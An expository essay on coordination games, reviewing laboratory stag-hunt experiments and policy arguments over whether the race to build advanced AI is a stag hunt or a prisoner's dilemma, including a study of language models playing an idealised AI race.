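*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment. Crawford (1991) describes its design and results in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort level in the group, minus 10 cents times their own level. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

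Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who goes higher alone pays 10 cents more per level and gains nothing, while one who goes lower saves 10 cents per level but loses 20. The players could not talk, and after each round they usually learned only the group's lowest effort. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent had dropped to level 1.

Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free, so that nobody had a reason to hold back. In the first round 84 percent of players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the charge for effort returned, effort collapsed again, and within five rounds 84 percent of players were choosing 1. They evidently understood which outcome was best, and they had just seen almost everyone choose it. People's choice of high effort when it is free is therefore poor evidence of what they will do when it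 is expensive.

Finally, some of the same people played in pairs, with the original payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 percent of the players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Effort showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

High effort is riskier in larger groups. Suppose everyone chooses either 1 or 7. Effort 1 brings a certain 70 cents, so effort 7 is better only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others choose 7. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50 percent sure of that partner, while a player with 15 others, who decide independently, needs to be more than 95 percent sure of each. Two players who stay paired across rounds have a further advantage, because one can give up a few cents to show the other that high effort is safe. Crawford thinks that only these fixed pairs tried to influence each other's later choices, and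 that everyone else used past rounds mainly to predict the next one.

Large groups do not always settle on the lowest effort. In a second set of experiments, van Huyck and colleagues made earnings depend on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Each player did best by matching the median, and a higher median was better for everyone. Groups of nine settled, nearly always within ten rounds, on the equilibrium nearest to where they happened to start. One or two careless members could no longer ruin the result, so a group that started with high effort kept it up.

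If a single reckless developer is enough to create the full danger, the race resembles the first game, and each additional developer makes it harder to trust that everyone will be careful. If the danger depended on how careful most developers were, the starting point would matter more than the number of developers.

### How often people hunt the stag

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from 970 participants in eight earlier experiments on the basic two-player stag hunt. Participants changed partners between rounds and could not send messages. To compare games with different payoffs, the paper rescales each game so that a player gets 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when both hunt hare. The rescaled games differ only in how much a player loses by abandoning either equilibrium alone. These two losses determine the belief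 threshold, which here is how confident a player must be that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same.

The table gives some of the games, with the share of players who chose stag in the first round and in the eighth.

| Loss from leaving joint stag | Loss from leaving joint hare | Belief threshold | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 91% | 96% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 69% | 90% |
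| 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 80% | 53% | 31% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 41% | 13% |
| 0.33 | 2.33 | 88% | 52% | 0% |

In the two games where stag was risk-dominant (a belief threshold below 50 percent), almost everyone hunted stag by the eighth round. Many players also did so in the games where hare was risk-dominant, but the share hunting stag ranged from 0 to 100 percent across sessions, so risk dominance is a poor guide to what any one group will do. The belief threshold is a better predictor. More people hunt stag when it is lower, and this pattern strengthens with experience.

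People hunted stag at different rates across the four games with a threshold of 80 percent, although theories based only on the threshold would predict no difference. Three of the games come from *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001), which was designed to separate the threshold from how much a player loses by making a mistake. Sixty-four people played each game, in groups of eight, for 75 rounds. By the eighth round, 31 percent hunted stag in the game where mistakes lost the most relative to the gain from joint stag, compared with 55 percent where they lost less and 71 percent where they lost the least. The 71 percent figure also includes players from a second experiment with the same payoffs.

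The cost of mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, because mistakes cost less in the fourth game with an 80 percent threshold than in the third, and it still ended with only 13 percent hunting stag. Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from how often the same two people could expect to meet. Stag was more common in the experiments where they would meet more often.

The technology race from earlier sections can be rescaled in the same way. When the damage is 3.5 times the prize, a racer who alone abandons joint caution loses 5, one who alone abandons joint recklessness loses 19.5, and joint caution is worth 45.5 more than joint recklessness. Dividing by 45.5 gives losses of 0.11 and 0.43, close to the game in which 71 percent still hunted stag in round 8. Recklessness is risk-dominant at that ratio, so the laboratory result is more hopeful than the theory, but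 only somewhat. If 71 percent of racers are cautious, two racers drawn at random are both cautious only about half the time. And since 71 percent is below the 80 percent threshold, the players who hunted stag would on average have earned slightly more by hunting hare.

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which each participant played sixteen stag hunts at once in every round. Stag again became more common as the threshold fell, but at intermediate thresholds people hunted it less often than in the earlier experiments. In some sessions participants earned lottery chances instead of money, which should remove the effect of their attitudes to risk, but this did not change how they played. People apparently hunt hare because they worry about what the other player will do, not simply because they dislike gambling.

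### Public and private information in the laboratory

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) used groups of 15 students to test the global-games prediction that there can be two equilibria only when information is public. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

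Each player chose between a guaranteed payment, either 20 or 50 points, and a risky option. The risky option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The number required was 15(80 − Y)/Z, so it fell as Y rose. Z was 60 in most sessions, which meant that nine players had to choose the risky option when Y was 44, but only five when Y was 60. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each player saw a private figure that could be off by up to 10 points in either direction. The risky option corresponds to caution in a technology race, because it pays only if enough others choose it too.

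Players in both kinds of session soon adopted a cutoff and took the risk whenever the figure they saw was above it. With T at 20 and Z at 60, a group that always reached the better equilibrium would have a cutoff of 20. The global-games argument requires each player to think every possible number of risk-takers among the other 14 equally likely, which gives a cutoff of 44. Groups with public information settled on cutoffs between these two predictions, while those with private information came closer to 44.

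Public information therefore made people somewhat more willing to rely on each other, and they earned more. It didn't make their behavior harder to predict, although in theory there are two equilibria when information is public. An earlier experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference between public and private information, and its players converged on the risk-dominant equilibrium in both. So the laboratory evidence gives some support to publishing an agreed estimate of a danger, but the effect is small.

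These groups of 15 were as large as the ones in which coordination collapsed in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment. They did better partly because, when Y was moderately high, success did not require everyone to cooperate. Getting nine of 15 people to cooperate is much easier than getting all 15.

### Messages, bonuses and slow growth

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, studied a stag hunt in which stag is the better choice only if a player thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to choose it. Without messages, 30 people played for 22 rounds and overwhelmingly chose hare. In other sessions, players could send non-binding messages about what they intended to do. When only one player in each pair could send a message, pairs reached the better equilibrium much more often but still often failed. When both could, they nearly always reached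 it.

When only one player announces a plan, the listener learns what the speaker intends, but the speaker still has to guess whether the listener believes it. Announcements from both players remove more of that doubt. Aumann argued that such promises are worthless. When experimenters tested his argument with one-way written signals, players who signalled before acting mostly reached the better equilibrium, even where hare was strongly risk-dominant. They also ran a prisoner's dilemma for comparison, where, unlike in the stag hunt, keeping a promise to cooperate was against the sender's interest. Most senders still made that promise, but neither they nor their partners usually cooperated.

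Other experiments start with groups that have already failed to coordinate on high effort. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, let small groups play a minimum-effort game with a low reward for coordination until most had fallen to low effort. They then raised the reward. Effort rose, and a small increase in the reward worked as well as a large one. When they later reduced the reward again, the groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

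This result is consistent with that of van Huyck and colleagues, whose groups abandoned high effort as soon as it became costly again. Brandts and Cooper's groups had only four members, and effort still cost them something while the bonus was in force. A player who saw the others choose high effort therefore learned that they were willing to pay for it, whereas the larger groups in the earlier experiment had learned only that people choose effort level 7 when effort is free.

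Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, avoided the early failure by starting with pairs, which usually coordinate well, and adding members slowly. Newcomers knew what the group had done before they arrived. Some of the groups grown this way still coordinated at high effort at sizes where groups that start large normally collapse to low effort. The group's history gave newcomers and existing members a reason to expect high effort from each other.

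Competition between groups can also improve coordination, depending on what it rewards. In one set of experiments, two groups played the minimum-effort game at the same time, and only the group with the higher minimum was paid. These groups coordinated better than groups playing alone. If effort stands for care, this contest rewarded the group whose least careful member took more care, whereas a technology race rewards speed.

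### A catastrophe with a known or hidden threshold

In all these games, failure means a smaller payment. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) added a catastrophe. Groups of ten announced nonbinding pledges, then could pay to reduce a shared danger. If their combined contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum.

When groups knew the threshold, most contributed enough to avoid the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation. But when groups knew only the threshold's possible range, contributions collapsed and catastrophe became almost certain.

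A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose the catastrophe costs each of ten players 15, contributions cost 0.5 a unit, and the group needs 150 units. If the other nine have given 15 units each, the last player can avoid losing 15 by spending 7.5 to give the same. The game is a stag hunt, in which everyone giving 15 units is an equilibrium and so is nobody giving anything, because no one wants to pay for all 150 units alone.

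Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. An extra unit within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1.5 to the group but only 0.15 to the player who pays 0.5 for the unit, so no individual wants to buy it, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is uncertain instead of the threshold, but still averages 15, the incentives don't change for a player who cares only about the average.

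Developers of a dangerous technology rarely know exactly how much precaution is enough. When the threshold for safety is uncertain, each has a reason to take slightly fewer precautions, and the experiment suggests that people do. A clear threshold that all of them recognised would make the problem a stag hunt again, even if they still disagreed about how bad the catastrophe would be.

### An artificial AI race

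*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game closer to a technology race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose between a safe option that moved their company forward one step and an unsafe option that moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they were tied.

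Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds however often they had been unsafe, and a player's unsafe choices never put their rival's earnings at risk.

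The data supported neither of the experimenters' two preregistered predictions. People were no more likely to choose the safe option when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and those who avoided risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose it in the race. The experimenters added the 10 percent condition after seeing how people played, and unsafe choices were moderately more common in that condition.

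The lack of a difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent is surprising if players choose a single policy for the whole race. A player who is always safe against an equally safe rival earns 59 points on average. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who is always unsafe against that rival earns 48.6. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a safe player earns 5.4 and an unsafe player 27.2. This would be a stag hunt in which safety is the better choice only if a player believes the rival is more than about 68 percent likely to be safe. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, it would still be a stag hunt, but that threshold would be only 3 percent, so nearly everyone should be safe.

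However, players could switch between safe and unsafe choices from round to round. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. Even in the 90 percent condition, that choice creates a risk of only 10 percent and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to be safe whatever happens. They can both stay safe in equilibrium only if each responds to what the other does, for instance by copying the other's last move. The unsafe choice also earns more points within each round, whatever the rival does. For both reasons, and because the damage is private, the experiment does not directly test a stag hunt with shared damage.

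The experiment does offer evidence about how people respond to a rival. In one regression, a player's odds of being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The experimenters had not planned this analysis, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. In the registered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link to the rival's last move is weaker and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

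The finding in the paper's title is even less secure. When both players had chosen safely in the last round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this effect is statistically significant only if the analysis controls for the player's first choice. The same estimates imply that a player who had just chosen unsafely was slightly more likely to do so again when ahead. Winners also chose unsafely more often than losers, presumably because players get ahead by making unsafe choices.

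### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the human players had been unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was closest to the human average.

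Most of the difference between people and models doesn't show up in averages. Pham and colleagues found eleven recurring patterns of play, which covered 87 percent of all the players' records but only about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. Humans showed all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. The rival's previous move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the distance between the two companies best predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

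A language model may not follow the game it is playing very well. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. When they supplied the arithmetic for each choice, the model's share of unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the game had not changed. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the story around the game affected the model's choices only when P meant safe.

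A model that reacts to such details may produce a believable race without weighing risk against reward at all. The larger models might have done better on the questions, but Pham and colleagues report this full set only for the small one. Their results are therefore some evidence of how particular systems behave under particular prompts, but very little evidence of how the people who run AI companies would behave.

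### From students to governments and companies

The leading AI developers and the governments involved are few and know each other. That makes them more like van Huyck and colleagues' fixed pairs, or Brandts and Cooper's groups of four, than like a group of fifteen strangers. The effects of small numbers and two-way messages ought to carry over, since they come from the structure of the problem and not from anything peculiar to students.

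But the fixed pairs had several rounds to recover from a bad start, and they saw the result of every round. A developer sees much less. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if both racers are cautious and 12 percent if one is reckless, so usually nothing goes wrong in either case. A careful racer that sees no accident therefore learns almost nothing about whether its rival was careful too.

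If the decisive race happens only once, the first-round figures are the relevant ones. Across Dal Bó and colleagues' games, between 41 and 91 percent of players hunted stag in the first round. If each developer independently has a 70 percent chance of being cautious, the chance that all are cautious is 49 percent with two developers and 17 percent with five. Earlier product releases could serve as practice rounds, but only if rivals can see what precautions each developer took.

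The exact percentages should not be applied to technology races, because games with the same belief threshold of 80 percent ended with anywhere from 13 to 71 percent of players hunting stag, and presenting sixteen games at once changed how people played. Participants also knew and accepted the payoffs, which the experimenter had set, whereas governments and companies have to estimate theirs and disagree about them. Students in Frankfurt took home between 17 and 22 euros on average and could not lose their own money, so the finding that attitudes to risk make no difference may well not hold when a company or a country could lose everything.

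Leaders also decide on behalf of organisations. A chief executive who would personally choose stag may answer to investors who prefer hare, and a government may be replaced partway through an agreement. These experiments don't test either case, because each participant decides alone and bears the result alone.

The largest gap is that no experiment described here combines a prize for the winner with a catastrophe that strikes everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg's players shared the damage but had no race to win. The AI race had a prize but no shared damage, which experimenters could add by changing one rule so that a setback for either company wipes out the earnings of both.

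## Which game the AI race resembles

Some writers think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, some think it is a stag hunt, and a few think caution can be the best choice even against a reckless rival. They mostly disagree about quantities that nobody has measured: how much winning is worth, how bad a catastrophe would be, how much speed helps, and how much danger a reckless racer adds. They also define caution differently. Some mean that a government develops AI more slowly, while others mean that it does not build the most powerful systems at all.

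### The case for racing

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race with China. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

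In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote these statements and set out four assumptions behind them: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. They represent this view with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does.

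In terms of the earlier models, advocates of racing think that V is enormous, because the winner would dominate the loser, and that speed is likely to decide who wins. Many also accept that AGI is dangerous, but they argue that slowing down would not make it much safer, because researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by studying them and using them as assistants. If so, rushing adds little risk. In the original example, where rushing raises a racer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, caution becomes the better choice at a D/V of 3 if a lone reckless racer adds 10 points of risk, but only at a D/V of 30 if that racer adds 1 point.

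Assuming that a rival will race does not help to show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country should race against a racing rival in a stag hunt too. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, relied on this assumption when campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. According to Roussel and colleagues, it pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, and concluded that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage. To show that racing is dominant, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the institute would have to argue that the United States should race even if it were sure that China had stopped.

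A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that the AI race will remain a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing also starts as one, but it becomes a stag hunt as the fish run out and cheating brings in less. AI progress doesn't use up a resource in this way, the first to succeed may keep its lead for good, and rivals cannot easily see each other's safety failures. The post concedes that if racing makes a developer more likely to lose control of what it builds, then racing alone is worth less than it seems, and the game moves towards a stag hunt. Its conclusion therefore depends on how much risk racing adds.

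### Three changes to the table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by revising their table in three steps.

| | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

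The first change rests partly on a reply to the claim that safety research needs advanced systems. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Even if every system did what its makers intended, the makers could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its completion.

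The second change reflects doubts about the prize, because a country one step ahead in AI may not be able to dominate a rival one step behind. It might need a much longer lead, which rivals could shorten by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres.

Neither of these changes produces a stag hunt. After the first, a country still gets 4 from racing and 3 from holding back if its rival is cautious, and 1 and 0 if its rival is reckless. After the second, racing and holding back are equally good against a cautious rival, so racing is still never worse. Only the last change, which raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, gives a country a reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt sooner if they had also reduced the payoff from racing alone to reflect the risk that a lone racer might lose control of its system too.

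They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, although in their final table a country still does better to race if its rival races. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is that committed. In their view, holding back makes a rival much less likely to race.

That influence can change which choice is better. Suppose a country thinks its rival has a 25 percent chance of holding back, whatever the country does. With the final payoffs, holding back is worth 1.25 and racing 1.5. Now suppose it thinks the chance is 40 percent if it holds back and 10 percent if it races. Holding back is then worth 2 and racing 1.2. This argument works only if the rival can see the restraint in time to respond.

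In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also denied that a race to AGI was under way. They argued that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in China's rhetoric or spending that it was racing to AGI. If they were right, American officials who justified racing by pointing to China risked starting the race they feared. Such evidence goes out of date quickly, though, and it bears more on what each side should have expected of the other than on the payoffs.

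### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why states should not race to build it. Only a sudden leap in capability could bring such an advantage, because rivals would have time to match or obstruct gradual progress. But a sudden leap would also be the hardest to control, and a system that could defeat any army would threaten the state that built it. On this view, V and D grow together, so a bigger prize does not necessarily lower D/V.

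A race could also lead to war, because a state that expects a rival's superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear weapons has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might refrain from attacking if it believed it had a good chance of winning the race itself. If so, most of the risk of such an attack comes from the first state to race, and a second racer adds little to it or even reduces it. In the simple model, caution and recklessness can both be stable when the first reckless racer adds more risk than the second.

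Their third danger is that a small group in control of superintelligence could overthrow democracy at home, even if its country won the race. This danger makes victory less valuable to citizens but could make it more valuable to anyone who expects to belong to that group, so its effect on the race depends on who makes the decisions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 percent confident that its rival will too.

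The 11 percent comes from illustrative payoffs, but the paper's assumptions about states allow a more careful estimate. It assumes that states care above all about survival, and that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as extinction. Let security be worth 1, and extinction or being at a rival's mercy be worth 0. Suppose that a race ends in disaster for everyone with probability p, whether one state races or both do, and that if both race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to win. Each state's payoffs are then as follows.

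| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0 |
| Race | 1 − p | (1 − p)/2 |

Winning the race gives a state only the security it would have had if nobody had raced. Even a very small chance of disaster therefore makes holding back the best response to a rival that holds back, so the game is a stag hunt whenever that chance, p, is above 0 and below 1. But a state does better by holding back only if its confidence that its rival will also hold back exceeds (1 − p)/(1 + p). This threshold is 82 percent when the chance of disaster is 10 percent, 33 percent when it is 50 percent, and 11 percent when it is 80 percent.

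Katzke and Futerman say that verification could make cooperation possible even if it were far from perfect. That is true if a race would very probably end in disaster, but at a risk of 10 percent the verification would have to be good. In their own example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build it.

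The argument also supports a joint halt much more strongly than a joint promise to be careful, because under such a promise one state would still win and have the other at its mercy. In the earlier example of such a race, mutual caution was stable only if a lone reckless racer raised the risk of catastrophe to about 39 percent.

### When caution pays even against a racer

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) shows how greater danger changes the game. Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds loses 1. A player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. With no danger, this is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Grace understands an ordinary arms race. If either player's building would destroy everything, so that both lose 10, neither has a reason to build.

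In an intermediate case, Grace supposes that there is a 50 percent chance of destruction if one or both players build. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, the builder's expected payoff is −1 and the other player's is −10. If both build, each can expect −6. Each player now wants to do what the other does, so the game is a stag hunt, but holding back is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 80 percent confident that the other will hold back too.

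Grace's payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, holding back is best whatever the other player does. She points out that the numbers are invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the expense of building. If the loss from destruction were 100 instead of 10, the stag hunt would begin at a probability of about 8 percent. It would still end at 90 percent, because a player who holds back cannot prevent destruction that the other player's project may cause.

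In another of Grace's models, caution is the best response to a reckless rival even though the danger is modest. A misaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A developer that gives up all its speed for safety cuts its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but its safety research brings the rival halfway to a safe system.

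If moving halfway to safety halves the danger, it saves about 7 percent of the value of a good future. Losing the race would reduce that value by much less, because the rival would use a safe AGI almost as well. Grace gives the rival only a 5 percent chance of spoiling the result, so an even chance of winning is worth about 2.5 percent. The gain from winning is small compared with the damage from unsafe AGI, and precaution also makes the rival's system safer. Someone who expected the rival to use AGI to impose a dictatorship would set V far higher and could reach the opposite conclusion from the same model.

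Grace also doubts that economic and strategic pressures are as hard to resist as people assume. Most countries have hardly pursued cloning or genetically altering people, although no general agreement stops them and Grace thinks doing so would make them more competitive. This is some evidence that governments can leave a valuable technology alone without trusting one another. But advocates of racing expect superintelligence to let a country disarm a rival within months, which was never a prospect with human cloning.

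The table restates the positions as claims about the quantities in the simple model.

| Position | Prize and damage | How much speed helps | Danger added by rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing pays whatever the rival does | Defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe, so D/V is low | A great deal | Small, because delay does little for safety |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | The prize is uncertain and the damage great | Less than advocates think, since rivals can steal or sabotage | Large |
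| Katzke and Futerman | A decisive prize implies equally great damage | A great deal | Large, even if only one state races |
| Grace's example of caution against a racer | A rival's victory is tolerable, so D/V is high | A great deal | Each side's precaution makes the other's system safer |

The main disagreement is about the last column. Someone who thinks defeat would be terrible and speed decides the race may still favour joint restraint if rushing adds enough danger. Abraham and colleagues' model likewise produces either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how much damage acceleration causes.

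### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One, high trust, is a belief about what the others will do. The other four correspond to the four payoffs in a two-by-two game:

- Shared upside: developers gain a lot if all of them are responsible.
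- Low advantage: a developer gains little by exploiting the others' responsibility.
- Low exposure: a developer loses little if it alone is responsible.
- Shared downside: developers lose a lot if none of them is responsible.

Shared upside and low advantage determine whether joint caution is an equilibrium. If it is, all four conditions lower the threshold, which is how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, the threshold is 33 percent. It falls to 20 percent if joint restraint is worth 7 instead of 5, racing alone 1 instead of 3, holding back alone 0.5 instead of 0, or a joint race 0.5 instead of 1.

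In a prisoner's dilemma, some of these changes have no effect on behaviour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first step increased the shared downside by making a joint race worse, but racing remained the dominant strategy. Public warnings about how badly an all-out race would end may therefore fail unless they also persuade a government that racing would be dangerous even if its rival held back.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting several mistaken beliefs, including that developers can safely ignore the risks and that their interests conflict more than they do. They also warn against an unjustified focus on relative gains. A government that counts every loss to its rival as a gain for itself overestimates V and may mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma.

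### A leader and a laggard

So far the two sides have been equals, but Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state is ahead. They find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

In the winner-takes-all version of their model, their measure of damage equals D/V. When skill matters much more than luck, a state that races wins 82 percent of the time against an equally capable rival that pauses. With their 15 percent risk from a winner that raced, the formulas give the following ranges of D/V.

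| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The leader gains little by racing because it will probably win anyway. The laggard gains much more by racing if the leader pauses, so it will hold back only if it fears catastrophe more than the leader must. The range in which the race is a stag hunt narrows as the lead grows and disappears once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79 percent.

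Whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt therefore depends partly on how far one leads the other. If the gap is small, each may only need assurance that the other will pause. If the gap is large, assuring the laggard that the leader will pause could encourage the laggard to race, but a sufficiently worried leader will pause without any assurance. At a ratio of 5, two equal states could be stuck in a race, while a state with a 73 percent chance of winning would pause, and its rival would then pause too.

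When the outcome depends more on luck, racing gives less of an advantage. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, the stag hunt range for equal states shifts from 1.6–8.9 to about 0.8–2.2, so a pause becomes the only stable outcome at a much lower level of damage.

Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a moratorium, but that the perceived danger is rising. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. D has therefore become more prominent, but D/V may not have risen, because the same advances that make AI more frightening may also make governments more eager to have it first.

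### When the racers disagree about the danger

In the simple model, the cautious equilibrium disappeared if even one government saw little danger. With Grace's payoffs, a government that thinks building has a 20 percent chance of destroying everything builds whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the chance at 60 percent then expects −7 from building and −10 from holding back, so it builds too, even though it thinks the race will probably destroy everything.

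Inspections would not help, because the confident government would build even if it trusted its rival completely. It would hold back only if it were convinced that the danger is above 45 percent.

Suppose instead that both governments think the chance is 60 percent, but each believes the other thinks it is 20 percent. Each then expects the other to build, so both build. Joint restraint becomes possible once each learns what the other thinks, even if neither changes its view of the technology. This is why Askell and colleagues want developers to make their understanding of the risks common knowledge.

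Grace makes a related point about American officials who say they would slow down if it were not for China. If they mean it, China is well placed to reduce the danger, because it could propose a joint slowdown and the United States would accept. The offer would also test the officials' sincerity.

### What statements and conduct reveal

In the exchange at Davos, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

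The exchange fits a stag hunt, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma almost as well. In both games, players prefer joint caution to joint recklessness, so an honest player in either would welcome a joint pause. The games differ in that a player in a prisoner's dilemma would like everyone else to pause while it carried on, but nobody would admit to that in public. Amodei's concern that a slowdown would be hard to enforce doesn't show which game it is either, because people often use "enforceable" both for penalties, which a prisoner's dilemma requires, and for reliable inspection, which may be enough in a stag hunt.

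Staying cautious when rivals are cautious would distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but it is hard to observe. Rivals must be cautious, and each must be confident that the others are. The caution must also continue when cheating would go unnoticed, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma may also be cautious if it fears retaliation.

A company might reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without them. That policy would show how the company responds to recklessness, but the response is the same in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep its safeguards for as long as competitors keep theirs would be better evidence of which game the race resembles, but only if the company kept the promise when breaking it was profitable.

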